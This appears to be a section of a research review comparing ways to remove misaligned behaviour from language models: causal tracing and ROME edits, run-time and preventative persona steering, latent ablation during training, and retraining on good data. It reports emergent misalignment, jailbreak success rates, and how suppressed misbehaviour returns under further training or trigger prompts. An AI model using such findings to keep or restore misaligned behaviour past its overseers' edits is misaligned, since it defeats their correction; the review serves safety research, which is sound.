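In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters and 28 layers. They took 652 facts that the model completed correctly, such as the country where the Autonomous University of Madrid is. For each fact, they measured which layers seemed to store it and how well an edit worked at different layers.

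The researchers used causal tracing to locate each fact. They added random noise to the model's representation of the subject so that the model no longer predicted the right answer. In an example about the Space Needle, the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They then copied the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers from the run without noise into the noisy run, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. The tracing effect is 1 if all of it returns and 0 if none does.

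To edit a fact they used ROME, a method that makes a rank-one change to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as Sweden instead of Spain. They scored each edit by

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the false answer. An edit that raises it from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7/0.8, or 0.875.

Locating a fact by tracing hardly helped predict how well an edit at a given layer would work. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its edit score was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

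ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one or five layers, and for erasing or strengthening a fact instead of replacing it. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. The link was strongest when Hase and colleagues trained the model to give the right answer from the noisy input, a task that closely resembles tracing but has little practical use.

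They suggest that many layers could store a fact and only some happen to, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. If so, tracing shows where information travels through the model, but not where to intervene. They tested only short factual prompts in two fairly small models.

Later work extends the objection. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that try to make a model forget something by updating only selected parameters. It argues that earlier evaluations were not thorough enough to show whether these methods work. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* considers the reverse inference, that a successful edit identifies the right location, and proposes judging a location by the best possible edit there.

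The objection is weaker when researchers choose features by intervening on them. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) chose 20 latents because steering with them could both cause and repair misbehaviour, then reduced emergent misalignment by restraining those latents during training. Restraining random latents, or those whose activations had changed most, had no effect or only a partial one.

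### Steering at run time

Steering a finished model depends on the chosen direction still controlling the behaviour, which it often does only partly. For example, removing Nadaf's persona directions from a misaligned model reduced its misalignment by about a third.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result in Llama 3.3 70B. After fine-tuning on risky financial data, the model gave misaligned answers 40.7 percent of the time. Steering it towards honesty with a direction taken from the original model lowered this to 24.2 or 20.8 percent, depending on the steering method. Its score on an honesty test rose from 46.2 percent to 79.4 or 74.6, compared with 56.3 for the original model. Steering overcorrected honesty but left more than half of the misalignment in place, as we would expect if honesty is only one of several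 things that changed.

Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, chose what to remove by comparing language models before and after further training taught them to process images. They took a sparse autoencoder for the original model, continued training it on the image-capable model's activations, and kept latents that responded to images and whose directions had rotated most. From these they selected latents that fired more often on a target task, such as judging where objects are, and still fired when a neutral question replaced the original one.

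Removing a single latent's direction at every layer could weaken a specific ability. In three models, removing a top spatial latent lowered accuracy on spatial questions by 10 to 15 points on average, but changed accuracy on general image questions by at most 1.5 points. Batra and colleagues scored each latent on the examples that activated it most, so the effect on spatial questions in general is probably smaller. In PaliGemma 2, one of the three models, removing a latent for reading text lowered reading accuracy by 17 points on average. Removing the top latent for each of six kinds of harmful content lowered the success rate of attacks on the model by 18 to 28 points.

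Comparing the models helped the researchers find an edit with fewer side effects, though not a stronger one. When they skipped the comparison and chose which latents to remove only by how often they fired, spatial accuracy fell by 15 points, but accuracy on general questions fell by 26. Removing random latents had almost no effect on either.

The safety results also suggest a lot of redundancy. Across 1,061 candidate latents, removing a single latent lowered the attack success rate by an average of 9.7 points. If these effects added up, removing eleven average latents would lower it by more than 100 points, so many of the effects must overlap. For a minority of the latents, removal made the model's output collapse instead of causing a refusal, so a lower attack success rate is not enough to show that an edit worked as intended.

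Batra and colleagues also steered PaliGemma 2 to improve it. Their method raised spatial accuracy by 12.6 points, compared with 9.0 for ordinary steering at one layer. Half of the extra 3.6 points came from steering at more layers and half from adding the latent's own direction. On reading text, their method gained 4.0 points and ordinary steering gained 2.2.

Steering can have side effects that its designers don't measure. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) found that steering models to stop refusing harmless requests made them more vulnerable to jailbreaks, even when the steering controlled for refusal behaviour. Run-time steering also works only while someone applies it, so it offers no protection once other people can run the weights without it.

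### Holding a direction out during training

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations for traits such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. To find one, researchers have a model answer the same questions under a prompt that encourages the trait and under one that discourages it, then subtract the second set's average activations from the first's. In preventative steering, they add the vector during fine-tuning and stop afterwards.

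Adding a bad trait during training can prevent the model from acquiring it. Suppose fitting the training data requires malice of strength 4. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights until they supply all 4. If researchers add 4 by steering, the weights don't need to supply any, and the malice disappears when the researchers stop steering. If they instead subtract 2 during training, the weights have to supply 6, all of which remains afterwards. This matches the explanation Drake and Eberstadt suggested when steering away from a persona direction backfired.

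In principle, preventative steering can work with a single direction if steering along it is enough to fit the data, even if the behaviour can also arise through other directions. Fitting the data this way removes the training pressure to change those other directions. Blocking a direction leaves the pressure in place, so it works only if the blocked directions cover every easy way for the model to learn the behaviour.

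Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues compared several defences on Qwen2.5-7B in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025). They trained the model on four sets of bad examples, covering code, law, medicine and security. They wanted to prevent broad misalignment while still letting the model learn the narrow task, even though that task was to give bad answers. The table shows percentages averaged over the four sets. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which a smaller model learned school mathematics by reinforcement learning, starting from 66.3 percent accuracy.

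| Defence | Broad misalignment | Bad answers on the narrow task | Incoherent answers | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 | 90.7 |
| Preventative steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 | 38.3 |
| KL penalty for departing from the original model | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 | 87.7 |
| Random good examples mixed in | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 | 91.3 |
| Selected good examples mixed in | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 | – |

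Preventative steering was the most effective method, but the model also learned less of the narrow task in every domain except code. In the mathematics experiment, steering destroyed much of the model's existing ability, and even at a fifth of the strength the model learned nothing. This may be because the model wrote its own practice answers with the malice vector active. Preventative steering caused no such loss in supervised training on harmless tasks. On questions in Faroese, the model trained with it scored 48.8 percent, compared with 41.6 percent for ordinary fine-tuning.

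In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found weaker results for sycophancy and hallucination. Three models fine-tuned to show these traits scored 89 to 100 percent for them, and still scored 28 to 95 percent with the strongest preventative steering. Accuracy on a general knowledge test varied by at most 2.1 points across steering strengths.

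The steering also changed how the models responded to harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the hallucination vector during training lowered the success rate of a standard set of attacks from 72.3 to 4.4 percent, a much larger effect than it had on hallucination. Tang and colleagues suggest that the training data had eroded the model's refusals and that steering mostly prevented this. In Llama 3.1 8B, the sycophancy vector raised the attack success rate from 8.2 to 11.9 percent. Each result comes from a single run, so the smaller change may be noise. The larger one suggests that a persona vector can affect much more than the trait it is named after.

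Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the blocking approach. It removes chosen directions from the activations during fine-tuning, but not when the finished model runs. According to Drake and Eberstadt, it reduced misalignment from insecure code about tenfold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and about sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) points out that someone must interpret the features for each new model, and proposes stopping training early as a simpler defence. But under adversarial prompts, an early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained version.

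Blocking can also remove too much, since Nadaf prevented the narrow behaviour along with the broad misalignment.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu use a milder restriction. For each of their 20 latents, they penalise only movement in the direction associated with misalignment. If a latent that rises with misalignment has strength z_base in the original model and z_ft in the model being trained, its penalty is

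ReLU(z_ft − z_base)².

A rise from 1 to 3 gives a penalty of 4, and a fall from 1 to 0.5 gives none. On average across six kinds of bad training data, the penalty reduced misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B by 93 percent, raised incoherent answers by 2.7 percentage points, and lowered performance on the narrow task by about 4 percent. The same 20 latents, which the researchers found using only financial advice, worked for all six. A stronger penalty in the financial model lowered misalignment from 40 to 2.8 percent, but 12 percent of answers were then incoherent.

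In the paper's own comparison, this method gave a better trade-off than preventative steering, run-time steering or a KL penalty. These results are good evidence that targeting a few features during training can be useful, at least for emergent misalignment.

### Changing selected weights

Directly editing weights assumes that the part of the weight change that causes a behaviour can be separated from the rest. Subtracting a weight difference made GPT-2 less toxic, but the three edits Nadaf tried after training left the misaligned persona in place.

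Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested how long such edits last. They built steering directions into the weights of five models. One edit reduced the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 90 to 6 percent on average, and the other shortened answers from 108 to 61 tokens.

They then trained the edited models further on ordinary data. Supervised fine-tuning removed 69 percent of the effect on refusals, although only about 0.1 percent of the examples contained a refusal. It removed 27 percent of the effect on length. Reinforcement learning from human feedback removed only 2 percent of the effect on refusals and none of the effect on length. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the training method may not explain the contrast.

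Further training reversed less than 1 percent of the edit to the weights, even in models whose old behaviour had largely returned. Checking that an edit is still in the weights therefore does not confirm that it still works. Glass and colleagues did not trace how the old behaviour returned, but they suspect that the models developed other ways of producing it.

### Further training on good data

Further training is the natural choice for a diffuse change because it doesn't require knowing where the behaviour is located. It needs examples of the right behaviour. In GPT-4o, training on about 120 such examples almost eliminated emergent misalignment.

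Mixing good examples into the original training can prevent the problem. Kaczér and colleagues selected examples by comparing the loss of deliberately misaligned models with that of an aligned one:

s = (L_misaligned − L_aligned) / (L_aligned + ε),

where ε is a small constant that keeps very low losses from dominating the ranking. An answer with a loss of 1.5 in the misaligned models and 1.0 in the aligned one scores about 0.5. Training on high-scoring answers makes malice a poor way to lower the loss. The researchers left out refusals, which had made the model less coherent.

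Adding 5 percent of such examples reduced broad misalignment by 94 percent on average and did not reduce performance on the narrow task. The main drawback was that 13 percent of answers were incoherent, about three times as many as with preventative steering but fewer than with no defence.

Good data may not remove everything behind a behaviour, as the toxic persona latent that stayed elevated in the retrained GPT-4o suggests.

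### Why a removed behaviour can return

In the earlier example, ten features cause misbehaviour when they add up to more than 5. Removing two of them leaves 4.8, which stops the misbehaviour, but further training needs to add only a little over 0.2 to bring it back. If a single feature had supplied the whole total, removing it would also stop the misbehaviour, but training would have to add more than 5 to bring it back.

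Ustaomeroglu and Qu saw misalignment return in this way when they kept training on the same bad data for several epochs. It came back gradually despite strong penalties on the 20 latents, even when they froze every layer after the one containing those latents. Replacing that layer's activations with the original model's eliminated the misalignment, so the signal for it was already present in that layer. They searched the layer again and found other latents that could steer the behaviour, so the first 20 had been the easiest route to misalignment but not the only one. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

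A behaviour can also return without retraining. When Nadaf gave one of the edited models a trigger prompt, its preference for misaligned answers rose above the threshold for counting misalignment as having returned. Edited models therefore need testing in contexts likely to bring out the old behaviour, as well as on neutral questions.

### Choosing an edit

Run-time steering is the easiest edit to test, so it makes sense to try it first. If it fails, holding the same direction out during training may still work, as it did for Nadaf's persona directions. Every test should include random directions or latents as a control, and a check on unrelated skills. It should also use more than one safety benchmark, because Tang and colleagues found that scores on different benchmarks could move in opposite directions.

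| Edit | What to measure first | When to rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Steering at run time | How the behaviour and coherence change as the steering gets stronger | The behaviour stops only when answers become incoherent, or other people will run the weights without the steering |
| Holding a direction out during training | Whether a trial run still learns the intended skill, and whether the behaviour returns when training continues for longer | The skill disappears, the behaviour returns, or retraining from the earlier model is impossible |
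| Changing selected weights | Whether the same edit works as well elsewhere, and whether the behaviour survives further training on ordinary data | The behaviour returns after training that users are likely to do, or adding the direction back restores it as easily as before |
| Further training on good data | Behaviour on topics and triggers that the good data does not cover | The behaviour persists there, or no reliable examples of the right behaviour exist |
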